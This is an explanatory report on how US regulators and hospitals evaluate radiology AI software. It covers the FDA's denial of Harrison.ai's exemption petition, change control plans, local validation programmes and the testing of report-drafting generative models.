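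Several of the recommendations were meant to close that loophole. The college wanted the earlier clearance to be for the same device type and a relevant kind of image, so that clearance of a chest X-ray product could not exempt a chest CT product. It also thought that clearance for a narrow model should not usually cover a product built on a foundation model. It asked for public summaries to replace the 510(k) summaries that would disappear, audits by the FDA, and compulsory participation in an independent national registry that compares performance between sites. The college runs such a registry and named it as an example, so it had an interest in that recommendation. It moved closer to Harrison.ai's position in thinking that reader studies might matter less, and standalone accuracy more, if only qualified readers could use an exempted product.

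The National Center for Health Research, a think tank, opposed any broad exemption and criticized the FDA's four factors. Its *NCHR Written Comment on Exempting AI and Computer-Assisted Medical Devices* (2026) argued that an older device's clean history tells you little about a new device, and that nobody really knows the history because reporting is voluntary. It gave the example of early detection software for mammograms, which spread widely before there was good evidence on patients. A large study published in 2015 found that the software did not improve sensitivity, specificity or the cancer detection rate.

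ImageChecker, the first of these products, came to market through premarket approval, the FDA's strictest route. Strict review therefore did not keep software of doubtful benefit off the market, which supports the case for gathering more evidence from actual use. But that evidence took many years to arrive, and by then the software was in wide use.

### The FDA's denial

The political climate seemed to favor Harrison.ai. Aguilar (2026) reported in *An AI startup floats FDA deregulation, using an obscure backdoor* that the Trump administration had promised deregulation and that Rick Abramson, the new head of the FDA's Digital Health Center of Excellence, was a former senior executive at a Harrison.ai subsidiary. The FDA still rejected the petition, in a 16-page letter dated 1 April 2026. Carey gives the fullest account of the agency's reasoning in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption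 arguments*.

**One clearance does not prove competence.** A finding of substantial equivalence applies to one device. It does not certify the company's methods, which may change for the next device. A new task also requires different clinical knowledge, different data and a different way of establishing the truth about each case. This objection seems right. Pre-Cert at least had FDA staff examine the company, but Harrison.ai left that step out of its petition and treated a single earlier clearance as a substitute.

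**Experienced makers still submit flawed tests.** The FDA looked at all the devices it had cleared under one CAD product code over several years. It had put every one of the submissions on hold, which means that it stopped the clock and asked for more information. In each case the reasons included problems with the performance tests or their results, and many of the makers already had a CAD authorisation. (Harrison.ai's account of the letter has performance testing as the reason in "most cases".)

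Harrison.ai took the same 100% hold rate as a sign that the FDA asks for too much. The rate does show that experience did not guarantee an acceptable submission, but we would expect it both if every maker's tests were weak and if reviewers always asked for more. All these devices were eventually cleared, so the value of the review depends on what changed before clearance. The review protected patients if makers had to correct inflated accuracy figures or drop claims, but mostly just delayed clearance if they only reformatted their tables.

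**Detection and diagnosis need different tests.** The petition grouped CADe, CADx and CADe/x together, arguing that their special controls are largely the same. The FDA replied that they need different methods of evaluation. Testers of a CADe product need to know where every lesion is and how many false marks the software makes. Testers of a CADx product start from a finding the doctor has picked out, and need to know whether the scores separate cancers from harmless lesions. A maker could be good at the first kind of test and have no experience of the second. The college's suggestion to require an earlier clearance of the same type would have answered this objection, but not the one about competence.

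**Users cannot readily see the errors.** Harrison.ai claimed that radiologists would notice a harmful change in the software by looking at the images. The FDA gave screening mammograms as a counterexample. The image alone often cannot show whether a suspicious area is cancer, so a doctor may need a biopsy to find out whether the software flagged it correctly.

Missed cancers are even harder to notice. Suppose a radiologist reads 5,000 screening mammograms a year, 25 of which show cancer, and the software's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%. The software would miss about five cancers instead of two or three. The radiologist would have to notice those few extra misses over a year, and would know about them only if someone found the cancers another way. Harrison.ai's claim is more plausible for findings that are easy to see once someone looks, such as a large collapsed lung, but the company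 made the claim for all four device types.

**A low count of reported harms does not show that harms are rare.** The petition stressed how rarely these products appear in adverse event reports. Aguilar (2026), in *FDA rejects proposal to deregulate AI devices*, reports the FDA's reply that makers and hospitals do not record failures such as false positives as adverse events, and that the FDA's own review may have helped keep the numbers low. The first point is convincing. The American College of Radiology had described the same thing from the doctor's side, since a radiologist who disagrees with the software normally just writes up the scan and moves on. The second point is possible, but the FDA said only that review "may play a role".

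The petition would have let each maker judge the risks of its own product and decide how much monitoring was enough, with no way for the FDA to assess the monitoring plans. The agency called this "neither consistent with the statute nor in the best interest of public health". The legal objection depends on how the petition was drafted. The law already lists postmarket surveillance among the special controls that the FDA can impose, so the agency could have written one set of monitoring rules for all makers.

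The FDA would still have had to enforce them. A 2024 Government Accountability Office report, quoted in STAT's *A Provocative Proposal Asks the FDA to Let Some AI Devices* (2026), found that the FDA itself considered its market surveillance "inadequate". The petition's case also depended on monitoring being able to catch a decline in time, which is a separate question.

The FDA also considered its four factors, according to Arnold & Porter's *Virtual and Digital Health Digest* (2026). It found that the devices still pose meaningful risks, that nobody has yet established what makes them safe and effective across all their uses, and that changes could affect their safety or even their class.

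### After the denial

The FDA suggested that makers instead use predetermined change control plans and talk to the agency before they file. Harrison.ai replied that the plans, as the FDA runs them now, don't address the main problem, because the evidence required for a product with many findings stays the same.

The company has since stopped trying to avoid review and is now trying to change what reviewers ask for. It has backed three ideas from the public comments. The first is for the FDA to accept standalone tests in place of reader studies. That would make products with many findings far cheaper to test, but the FDA would have to assume that doctors will use the output well. The second is to accept more data from outside the US. Some of it comes from very large numbers of patients, though a maker would still need to show that it applies to American scanners and hospitals. The third is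 to count time saved as a clinical benefit, which is reasonable only if accuracy holds up when doctors read faster.

The FDA has begun to relax some device rules outside medical imaging. Under a pilot called Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes, it will choose not to enforce certain requirements for digital health products that join a Medicare payment scheme for chronic disease. The law firm Arnold & Porter expects the results to influence how the agency regulates AI.

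### Evidence that could change the outcome

The most useful evidence is probably in the FDA's own files. For the second and later products of experienced makers, the agency could compare what each company first submitted with what it eventually sold. If the accuracy figures and permitted uses hardly ever changed, the petition's central claim would look much stronger. The comparison would need many cases, because even if the FDA checked 100 such products and found no serious problem, the true rate of serious problems could still be as high as about 3% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval).

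Harrison.ai, which says its software is in use at more than 1,000 sites and has affected 6.7 million patients, could also supply evidence. It could report the software's accuracy for each finding at a good sample of those sites, and the number of patients whose disease doctors caught earlier because of the software. Those figures would show what Americans are missing far better than a count of findings does. Data from sites where the software had got worse and the company's monitoring had detected the decline would have helped with the FDA's last objection.

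The company has also asked the FDA to track products whose makers remove findings or narrow the permitted use during review. This is a good idea for both sides, because a dropped finding may be useful but too expensive to test, or it may have failed its test. The FDA does not systematically record even that a finding was dropped.

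## The case for approving future changes in advance

When the FDA refused Harrison.ai's petition, it suggested that makers use predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). A product with a plan still goes through ordinary review, but the FDA reviews a list of future changes at the same time. The maker can then introduce those changes without a new submission if each one passes the tests in the plan.

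### Locked and adaptive algorithms

A locked algorithm gives the same output for the same image until its maker releases a new version, while an adaptive algorithm keeps changing as it learns from new data. Software on the market is generally locked, according to *AEGIS*, a proposed system for overseeing medical AI that changes after sale.

Locking means hospitals run the same model the maker tested. But suppose a hospital buys new X-ray equipment and the software starts to miss collapsed lungs. The maker might be able to retrain the model within weeks, but would then normally have to wait months for a new 510(k) clearance. Meanwhile, the hospital has to accept the misses or switch the software off. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (2024) makes the general point that a model that never receives updates can also endanger patients.

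An adaptive algorithm might adjust to the new equipment by itself, but within months the hospital would be using a model that nobody had tested. The algorithm could also reinforce its own mistakes if it treats radiologists' reports as correct and the radiologists have come to rely on the software.

*Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2019) argued that the choice between locked and adaptive algorithms misses the main risks. These include dataset shift, which can make a locked model less accurate even if its code stays the same, and instability, where a small difference in the data produces a large difference in the output. The paper proposed continuous, cooperative monitoring of how each system works as its surroundings change, and concluded that regulators should not treat approval as a single event.

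They were criticising an FDA discussion paper from April 2019, which introduced the PCCP, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. They are clearly right that accuracy can change even when the code is locked. But monitoring can only show that something has gone wrong. Someone still has to decide whether the repaired version is fit for use, and a plan sets the test for that decision in advance. When makers change products under a plan, the FDA now also expects them to monitor those products.

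### The parts of a plan

Congress gave the plans a legal basis in 2022. The FDA issued its final guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024 and a new version in August 2025, which keeps the same three parts.

The first part, the description of modifications, lists each change and the reason for it. The FDA wants a small number of specific changes that the maker can test, so "improve the model" would be too vague. A maker might list retraining to raise sensitivity, support for another brand of scanner, or better performance in a group of patients for whom the maker previously had too little data. The maker also states how often it expects to update the software, whether every hospital will get the same update, and whether a person or the software will make the change. The FDA will consider plans for automatic updates but recommends that makers limit how much these updates can change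 the software.

The second part, the modification protocol, explains how the maker will carry out each change:

- **Data.** The maker describes where new images will come from, how it will establish the truth about each case, and how it will keep test images away from the engineers who train the model.
- **Retraining.** It specifies which parts of the model may change and what will trigger retraining, such as a set number of new images or signs of dataset shift.
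- **Performance tests.** It fixes the measures, the statistical tests and the results that a new version must achieve. If a version fails and the maker cannot resolve the failure, it must record the result and leave the change out.
- **Rollout.** It explains how it will install the update, revise the labelling, inform users and watch for problems. The FDA also asks whether the maker can return hospitals to the previous version.

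The third part, the impact assessment, covers the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and the combined effect of making them all.

In 2023 the FDA, Health Canada and Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency agreed on five principles for plans that seek approval for future changes in advance. A plan should be focused and bounded, based on risk, supported by evidence, transparent, and written with the product's whole life in mind.

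### What a plan cannot cover

A plan cannot change a device's intended use. In an FDA example, software looks for misplaced feeding tubes on chest X-rays, and its maker retrains it on the same images to find pneumothorax as well, with the same sensitivity and specificity. The maker still needs a new submission because its plan did not cover pneumothorax. The FDA also thinks that most changes to the indications for use, meaning the conditions and patients a device is for, are too hard to judge in advance.

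A listed change can also fall outside the plan if the maker carries it out differently than the plan describes. In another of the FDA's examples, a company has to use a different reference standard from the one in its protocol, so it needs a new submission. Selling a device that departs from its plan would generally break the law, and the FDA could seize the product.

The plan also doesn't cover changes that nobody foresaw. This is a particular problem for products built on another company's foundation model, since the maker may not know what the next version will be like. According to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), a 2026 FDA discussion paper suggests that makers of generative AI devices could repeat a benchmark test after modifying them.

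### An invented example

Imagine a company whose software flags pneumothorax on chest X-rays. It works with two types of detector plate, the part of the machine that captures the image. Hospitals have begun to buy a third type that produces sharper pictures, and the company's plan allows it to retrain the model for the new plate. The retrained version must meet three conditions:

1. On images from the new plate, the whole 95% confidence interval for sensitivity must lie above 85%.
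2. On images from the old plates, measured sensitivity may be at most 3 percentage points below that of the original version.
3. In each subgroup named in the plan, including patients over 75, measured sensitivity on the old plates may be at most 5 points below that of the original version.

The plan sets similar conditions for specificity, and the new version meets them. On the new plate it finds 372 of 400 cases, or 93%, with a confidence interval of roughly 90% to 95%, so it meets the first condition. The results on the old plates are less straightforward.

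| Patients with pneumothorax (old plates) | Found by original version | Found by retrained version |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 75 or under (300) | 258 (86%) | 282 (94%) |
| Over 75 (100) | 86 (86%) | 78 (78%) |
| All (400) | 344 (86%) | 360 (90%) |

The retrained version finds 16 more cases overall but misses eight more among the older patients, so it fails the third condition and the company cannot release it. The company could add X-rays of older patients to the training data and try again. It could not restrict the new version to people aged 75 or under, because that would change the indications for use. In the meantime, hospitals with the new plate must do without software that would find more cases overall.

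Without the third condition, the company could have released the update and stayed within its plan. The FDA asks makers which high-risk subgroups they need to check, but sets no standard margin for how much worse a subgroup's results may get.

Small subgroups also make the results uncertain. If the two versions disagree on 16 of the 100 older patients, the confidence interval for the 8-point drop runs from almost zero to about 16 points. The company could require the whole interval to stay within the 5-point limit, but with so few patients, even a model that had not got worse would usually fail. To give such a model about an 80% chance of passing, the company would need to test it on about 500 older patients with pneumothorax.

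### Plans in use

Caption Health's automated ejection fraction software was one of the early imaging products with a change control plan. It uses heart ultrasound to estimate the share of blood that the main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat. RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI* describes how the FDA authorised it through the De Novo route (DEN220063) and created a new device type for measurement software with such a plan.

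Fibresolve reads chest CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. It has already been updated, and the second version adds a model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), a study involving Fibresolve's maker, IMVARIA, compared the two versions. Of 83 patients with the disease, the first version identified 34 and the second 37. Among 217 patients with other lung diseases, false flags fell from 29 to 26.

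The gain in sensitivity was 3.6 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −1.2 to 9.1, so it may be due to chance. Under the plan, the maker only had to show that the new version was less than 10 points worse than the original and still met the original minimums of 30% sensitivity and 80% specificity. A 10-point margin is generous for software that originally found only 41% of cases.

Few products have a plan. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted 28 plans among 168 devices from 2024 alone, 15 of them in radiology. If both counts were right, 2023 and 2025 together would have only 15 plans, which seems too few, so the researchers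 probably counted differently.

Dabek and colleagues could not identify what was holding makers back. Part of the reason may be that a maker with a plan avoids the later submission and the wait, but still has to collect data and test each version. The maker also has to design those tests before it knows which updates it will need. If the FDA finds problems with a plan and cannot resolve them with the maker, the maker can withdraw the plan and get the device authorised without one.

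### Small changes that add up

Critics worry that individually acceptable changes could add up to an unacceptable product. If each version may be 3 points less sensitive than the one before, five updates could lower sensitivity by 15 points. To prevent this, the FDA has makers compare each new version with the original as well as the latest version, which would keep the total loss to about 3 points. When a 510(k) applicant names a device with a plan as its predicate, the law also requires the applicant to compare its product with the version of that device from before any changes under the plan.

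This is a good answer for average accuracy, but two versions with the same sensitivity can miss different patients. The two versions of Fibresolve gave different answers for about 10 of the 300 patients, though their overall results were similar. Radiologists who have learned where one version tends to fail may have to learn again after an update, and a comparison of averages will not show them that the failures have changed.

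### Reuse of the test set

A maker that updates often will be tempted to reuse the same test images each time. Running the old and new versions on the same patients' images makes small differences easier to detect, and reusing images is much cheaper than collecting hundreds of new confirmed cases.

When makers reuse test data, scores can rise without any real gain, as they can with an independent evaluator's test set. This is especially likely if engineers see which cases the software missed and train the next version with those in mind. The FDA asks makers that plan to reuse test data how they will prevent this. A maker could have a separate team hold the images and report only whether a version passed.

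Fibresolve's developers tested both versions on the same 300 patients and acknowledge that this was not a new external validation. The patients came from registries and trials that gathered cases between 2005 and 2018, so the results cannot show how the update performs on the scanners hospitals are buying now.

### Knowing which version is running

Suppose ultrasound software measures a patient's ejection fraction as 52% in March, the maker updates the software in July, and the new version measures 46% in September. The patient's heart may have weakened, or the new version may give lower readings. A cardiologist who doesn't know about the update could start treating a decline that never happened.

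The FDA recommends that the labelling disclose the plan and, after each change, describe the change and the software's current performance. It also asks makers how they will show the version number to people looking at the results, and whether they will rerun earlier scans on the new model. Rerunning the March scan would answer the cardiologist's question.

Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that 74% of the plans in the Dabek study had a publicly described way of notifying users. Of those, 70% used changes to the labelling or instructions, but only 33% used a notice in the software itself and 30% wrote to users directly. The other plans may contain arrangements that the public documents leave out, but a hospital couldn't use those documents to check them before buying. Storing a version number with every result would be a cheap and more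 reliable safeguard.

### The European position

An update that counts as a significant change under the EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) may require a new conformity assessment. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026) says that makers often leave their models unchanged after sale because of the cost. A maker with an FDA plan could therefore update its American product while its European customers keep the old version.

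The EU's AI Act already makes an exception for changes that the maker described at the first assessment. But it does not specify how detailed the description must be, and its term "substantial modification" has no direct equivalent in the MDR, as *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out. So a change could qualify for the exception under one law and still need approval under the other.

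In December 2025 the European Commission proposed adding change control plans to the MDR. Notified bodies would sort changes into those that need no advance notice, those that need notice but no approval, and those that need approval first. Where appropriate, they would also agree on a change control plan with the maker, according to Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025). The industry association MedTech Europe (2026) strongly supports simpler rules for changes. The proposal was still in the legislative process in late August 2026. If it passes, Baker McKenzie expects a delay while notified bodies rewrite their procedures and contracts.

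Freyer and colleagues, whose affiliations include the device maker Philips, welcome the plans but doubt they will be enough, because makers of innovative products often cannot predict the changes they will need. They want EU guidance on the evidence a plan requires and on what should trigger a new assessment when a change falls outside it. Without common guidance, one notified body might accept a plan that another would reject, and makers would have a reason to choose the more lenient body.

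## The case for testing at every hospital

An update can pass every test in its change control plan and still perform badly at a particular hospital, because the maker tested it on images from other places. This is also true of the version the regulator first authorised. Many radiologists conclude that each hospital has to do part of the testing itself, because no central review can predict how software will perform there. Larson and his co-authors made local validation one of their five steps for the same reason.

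Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten (2026) tell hospital administrators in *ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI* that healthcare organisations remain responsible for validating software in their own settings, even after a regulator authorises it. Two of the three work for the American College of Radiology (ACR), which charges for a monitoring service that the article recommends.

### The software as part of a system

Four scholars from Harvard Law School and the business school INSEAD argued in *The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software* (Gerke, Babic and colleagues, 2020) that the FDA should assess the whole system around a product, not just the software. That system includes the staff who supply the data, the doctors who react to the output and the insurers who pay for the care that follows.

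Supporters of testing at every hospital argue mainly that the effects of software depend far more on staffing, training and workflow than the effects of a drug do, so test results are a poorer guide to practice. They cite an example from an FDA discussion paper, in which software warns staff that a patient is about to become unstable. A new version has the same sensitivity and false alarm rate but gives the warning 15 minutes earlier. If patients still seem fine when the alarm goes off, staff may come to distrust it and ignore it. A test of the software alone could not detect this.

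Payment can matter too. A regulator might allow a product on the understanding that doctors can always overrule it, but doctors will seldom do so if an insurer pays only for what the software recommends. The four point out that, oddly, more autonomous software may behave more predictably in practice, because less depends on how people react to it.

If this argument were followed to its conclusion, the FDA would authorise a product for one hospital at a time, perhaps only for specific trained users, and would treat even that decision as provisional. Gerke and colleagues compare this with Britain's fertility regulator, which licenses individual clinics to carry out mitochondrial replacement (a way to keep a mother's faulty mitochondria from passing to her child) and then approves each patient. But the British scheme covers two rare procedures, while the FDA would have to examine workflow, insurance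 and liability law for more than 1,000 radiology products at thousands of hospitals.

They accept that this is not feasible. The FDA lacks the expertise and resources, might need new legal powers, and has long held that it does not regulate the practice of medicine. They ask instead for smaller steps, such as fuller studies of how doctors and nurses react to the software's output, more training for users, inspections of how hospitals use the software, and trials in the kind of clinic where it will be used.

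If the regulator cannot test the software at each hospital, the hospitals are the obvious choice to do it, since they already have the scanners, patients and staff. Gerke and colleagues compare buying AI software to hiring a doctor, whose test scores do not show how well they will work in an existing team. But most local testing is narrower than they had in mind, because it measures the software's accuracy and not how staff respond to it.

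### What a local test involves

The ACR and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM) have written a practice parameter, a set of professional recommendations, on choosing, testing and monitoring imaging AI. The ACR council approved it at the college's 2026 annual meeting.

Under the draft that the ACR put to its council, a hospital that wants software to flag bleeding on head CTs would agree on an acceptable level of performance before seeing any results. Otherwise it may be tempted to accept whatever figure comes out, especially if it has already paid for the product.

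The hospital then collects recent scans from all its scanners and protocols, including poor-quality and low-dose images. Scans from machines it has replaced are of little use. Scans from consecutive patients keep the real mix of cases, which matters for counting false alarms. If these include too few bleeds to measure sensitivity, the hospital can add a separate set of older scans that show bleeds. If the software will also read children's scans, the hospital should include some in the test and report the children's ages.

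Next the hospital has to determine which scans actually show a bleed. The radiologist's original report is the cheapest source, but radiologists miss some bleeds. A common compromise is to have experts review only the scans on which the software and the report disagree, but then errors common to both go undetected. Suppose 100 patients have a bleed, the software finds 90, and the reports also miss four of the ten that the software missed. The hospital will know of only 96 bleeds and will calculate the software's sensitivity as 94%, when it is really 90%. Experts could reread a random sample of the scans that both called clear to estimate roughly how many bleeds the count leaves out.

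The software then runs silently, processing each new scan as it arrives without showing the result to anyone treating the patient. This can reveal faults that a test on stored images would miss, such as scans that never reach the software or results that arrive after the radiologist has finished reading.

If the maker lets users adjust the threshold, the hospital can now set it for its own patients. An emergency department that scans many people after minor falls may want fewer false alarms than a stroke centre does. The hospital should choose the threshold on one set of scans and check it on another, to avoid an inflated score. If the threshold is fixed, the hospital can only accept or reject the product.

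The framework in *Does It Work, Help, and Stay?* (2025) includes a limited trial before full deployment and a separate phase for judging whether the software is worth having. Before doctors rely on the output, the hospital should also decide who may switch the software off, and under what conditions. The ACR's draft addresses those conditions mainly for children. It suggests considering a rule to stop using the software if its accuracy among children drops significantly, if it repeatedly makes errors in routing their scans, or if doctors keep overriding its results. A numerical threshold makes such a rule harder to dismiss once a department is used to the software.

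The hospital should repeat at least part of the test whenever it adopts a new scanner, protocol or software version. Coombs and colleagues describe a case in which the software agrees with radiologists less often after a scanner upgrade. The hospital could trace the drop to the upgrade by sorting the results by scanner and software version, then raise it with the maker.

### Recognition, a registry and accreditation

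The ACR has built two programmes around these steps. One of them, ARCH-AI (ACR Recognized Center for Healthcare-AI), dates from June 2024 and recognises facilities that have a committee to oversee AI, an inventory of their AI products, and procedures for testing and monitoring them. The ACR's *Site Attestation Information* requires a documented process for local experts to assess software on local data. But facilities attest to all this themselves, and the ACR deliberately left the criteria loose. Recognition is therefore little evidence of how well the software works at a particular hospital.

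Assess-AI is a registry for monitoring software in use. Hospitals submit the software's results, details of the scans and patients, and the radiologists' reports with names removed. A large language model extracts findings from each report, such as whether the radiologist saw a bleed. The registry calculates how often the software and the radiologist agree, and compares that rate with national benchmarks and similar hospitals. It covers at least 12 uses, including bleeding in the brain, pneumothorax and bone age.

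The ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs* calls the language model's reading of the report "surrogate ground truth" and acknowledges that such models make mistakes. A bigger problem is that the software and the radiologist can agree and both be wrong. If the radiologist has seen the software's result and accepted it, an error they share counts as agreement.

Far more hospitals had signed up for the ACR's recognition program, ARCH-AI, than for its monitoring registry, Assess-AI, according to Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI*, published some time after the registry launched in late 2024. ARCH-AI had 22 health systems with 965 facilities, while only four systems were fully live in Assess-AI. Both numbers have probably grown since. The first sites outside the US gained ARCH-AI recognition in 2026, according to the ACR.

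On 1 December 2026 the college launched an accreditation programme, which will start with 10 pilot sites in early 2027. According to Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026), it will assess local testing, staff training and continuous monitoring, and will include some AI that the FDA does not regulate as a device. Radiology Business' *American College of Radiology to launch AI accreditation program* reported earlier that the college needed enough qualified peer reviewers to run the programme and expected to retire ARCH-AI once accreditation existed. Outside reviewers would fix the main weakness of ARCH-AI if they look at test results as well as paperwork.

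### Two attempts at local testing

PACS-AI is an open-source platform that takes scans from a hospital's image archive, runs AI models on them on site, and shows the results in a viewer that doctors already know. In *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026), its developers report on installations at six Canadian centres. Two use it on current patients, and the other four mainly analyse stored scans.

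Every model has to run silently before doctors see its output. The developers also send each model out with 10 benchmark scans and check that it gives the same answers at the new hospital as it did at their own, because different versions of a standard programming library processed images differently and changed the results. A fault like that arises during installation, so testing elsewhere would not reveal it.

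At the Montreal Heart Institute, three models processed 413 coronary angiograms (X-ray videos of the heart's arteries) between 6 June and 22 July 2026. This created 607 jobs, of which 92 failed, all because the study contained no images of the kind the model needed. Doctors there also rated about 15% of the platform's reports over 13 weeks, and 78% of their 638 ratings were positive. Of the 140 negative ratings, 41 were for a missed finding that was clinically important. Kadoury and colleagues warn against treating the ratings as a measure of accuracy, because doctors review flagged and disputed cases more often than others.

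The platform's developers found that model accuracy was rarely the obstacle. It was harder to build the means to run, monitor and correct the models. This is useful evidence about the work involved, but it comes from the developers themselves, at well-equipped centres, and they did not measure whether patients did better. A small hospital would need its own network integration and access to graphics processors with at least 48 gigabytes of memory before it could start.

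*Beyond Benchmarks* (Soliman, 2026) proposes a cheaper check for community hospitals. The tester takes CT scans with known lung nodules, alters them to imitate other scanner settings, and counts how many nodules the software still finds. Soliman tried this on 21 scans from a public collection, containing 126 nodules that at least three of four radiologists had marked. A freely available model found 57 of them (45%) on the original scans. With added noise, which imitates a lower radiation dose, it found 52 or 53. When Soliman averaged neighbouring slices to imitate slices 5 mm thick, the model found 33 (26%).

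A hospital could use such a test to learn that its thick-slice protocol doesn't suit a product before using the two together on patients. The percentages mean little, though. A few unusual scans can greatly change the result of a 21-scan test, and the model found none of the 10 nodules in one scan under any setting. The model's training data came from the same public collection, so this was not an external validation. A score of 45% on such familiar material may point to a problem in the set-up as much as to a weak model. Soliman did not report false alarms, and altered public scans cannot show how the software performs on a hospital's own patients.

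### Small hospitals and small samples

Local testing is hardest for the hospitals with the fewest resources. *Clinical, Cultural, Computational, and Regulatory Considerations to Deploy AI in Radiology* (Linguraru, Bakas and Aboian, 2024) recommends testing on local data but also describes a shortage of AI specialists, for whom even academic hospitals compete with technology companies. Under the ACR's draft, one person may fill several roles, and regional groups or makers may supply some of the help, though makers have a conflict of interest.

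The registry itself is fairly cheap. Fees run from $1,500 for a practice with up to five radiologists and five locations to $12,500 for the largest, plus $500 for organisations new to the ACR's registries. Staff time spent investigating disagreements is extra and probably costs more.

Even a willing hospital may have too few cases to measure accuracy precisely. Suppose it tests the bleed software on 500 head CTs, 50 of which show a bleed, and the software finds 45. The measured sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 96%. The hospital could detect a gross failure with this test, but it couldn't tell a good product from a mediocre one.

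If 20 such hospitals pooled their results and the overall sensitivity was also 90%, the interval would narrow to about 88% to 92%. But this average wouldn't show how the hospitals differ, which is the reason to test locally. Pooled data are more useful for comparing hospitals. A hospital that scores well below others with the same product and similar patients has reason to investigate, even if its own sample is small.

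Critics can also fairly say that hundreds of separate tests of one product waste effort, particularly if hospitals don't share their results. To reduce repetition, an independent evaluator could establish once whether the software can do the task, and hospitals with the same scanners and protocols could share a test. The ACR also offers a calculator that predicts a product's errors from the local prevalence of the disease. The calculator presumably relies on the product's published sensitivity and specificity, so it cannot replace checking those figures locally.

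### Dividing the duties between maker and hospital

The more testing a hospital does, the more easily a maker can blame the hospital when something goes wrong. The ACR's draft already makes practices and their doctors ultimately responsible and liable for care that involves AI. It also sets out what makers should do.

| | Maker | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Supply instructions for use, summaries of the training data and results for subgroups | Test on local data against criteria agreed in advance, and train users |
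| At an update | Notify customers beforehand and describe what has changed | Record the version and give users extra training |
| During use | Give the reason when the software rejects a scan | Monitor accuracy and subgroups, log overrides and review possible harms |

The FDA requires the instructions for use, but the other items in the maker's column are recommendations that the college cannot enforce. A hospital can make them binding by writing them into the purchase contract, though a small hospital may have little bargaining power.

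A hospital that skipped local testing might have to explain why in court. A concurring opinion in a 2003 Arizona case described documents like the ACR's practice parameters as useful for deciding what duty a doctor owes. But the ACR says its parameters do not set a legal standard of care, and in 2013 the Iowa Supreme Court declined to treat another ACR standard as a binding national rule.

*How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, a 2025 interview study, reports that the law requires makers to monitor their products, while hospitals mostly rely on standards and frameworks. Users do have some legal duties. US hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, and some states may also require doctors to report the AI's output. The EU's AI Act will add duties for users in 2028.

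In 2024 the US health department added an anti-discrimination duty under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. Since 1 May 2025, providers that receive federal funds have had to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use traits such as race, sex, age or disability as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. In October 2025 a federal court struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity but left this duty in place. The rule does not require a local accuracy test. The duty to identify tools may not cover software that receives only pixels, even if it is less accurate for some groups, though the rule's general ban on discriminating through such tools would still apply.

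Medicare or private insurers could make local testing routine without a new device law by making it a condition of payment when facilities use AI. US facilities already need accreditation to perform mammograms, and Medicare pays outpatient imaging centres for CT and MRI scans only if they are accredited. Unless insurers also paid for the testing, though, some small practices would probably give up the software rather than bear the cost.

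## The case for examining AI as doctors are examined

A hospital testing software that looks for bleeds on head CTs can mark each answer right or wrong, but if the software drafts a whole radiology report, the hospital has several paragraphs to mark. On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI, the kind that writes such text. The agency is considering testing it somewhat as medicine tests doctors, with an exam followed by a trial in practice.

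### Why a whole report is hard to test

Most imaging products give one of a fixed set of outputs, such as a mark, a score or a place in the reading queue. A report-drafting model writes free text, so its wording for the same finding can vary. One draft may describe "a small left pleural effusion" and another "blunting of the left costophrenic angle", and both may be right about the same fluid at the base of the lung. A tester therefore has to check whether each reported finding is real, in the right place and of the right severity, and then look for anything the draft left out.

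Many models choose their words partly at random, so they can also produce different drafts from the same X-ray. Suppose two products are tested on 100 patients who have a pneumothorax. Product A has a 90% chance of mentioning it in any draft, regardless of the patient. Product B always mentions it for 90 of the patients and never for the other ten. With one draft per X-ray, both products would mention it for about 90 patients, so the test wouldn't reveal the difference. With two drafts per X-ray, Product A would mention it at least once for about 99 patients, while Product B would still mention it for only 90.

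Drafts may contain invented findings too. Radiologists often compare a scan with an earlier one, so a model that learned from their reports may write "unchanged since the previous study" about a patient's first scan. An invented sentence can be harder to catch than a false mark on an image, because it reads like a true one and doesn't show the radiologist where to look.

Finally, the product may be built on another company's foundation model. The maker may not know what data went into that model, and the other company may update it after the maker has finished testing. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, quotes the FDA's doubts about using its usual method, testing a representative sample of inputs and outputs, for generative devices. The agency thinks the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large for that to be practical.

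### The products waiting for an answer

Aidoc's First Read, which drafts chest X-ray reports and received breakthrough designation in June 2026, builds on the company's foundation model, CARE. Aidoc's platform already runs in nearly 2,000 hospitals, according to Imaging Technology News. A subsidiary of Radiology Partners, a large US radiology practice, has a breakthrough designation for a similar tool, MedTech Dive reports. Harrison.ai, whose exemption petition the FDA had refused in April, announced its own designation in late November in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026).

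A designation is not an authorisation, and the FDA could still refuse any of these products.

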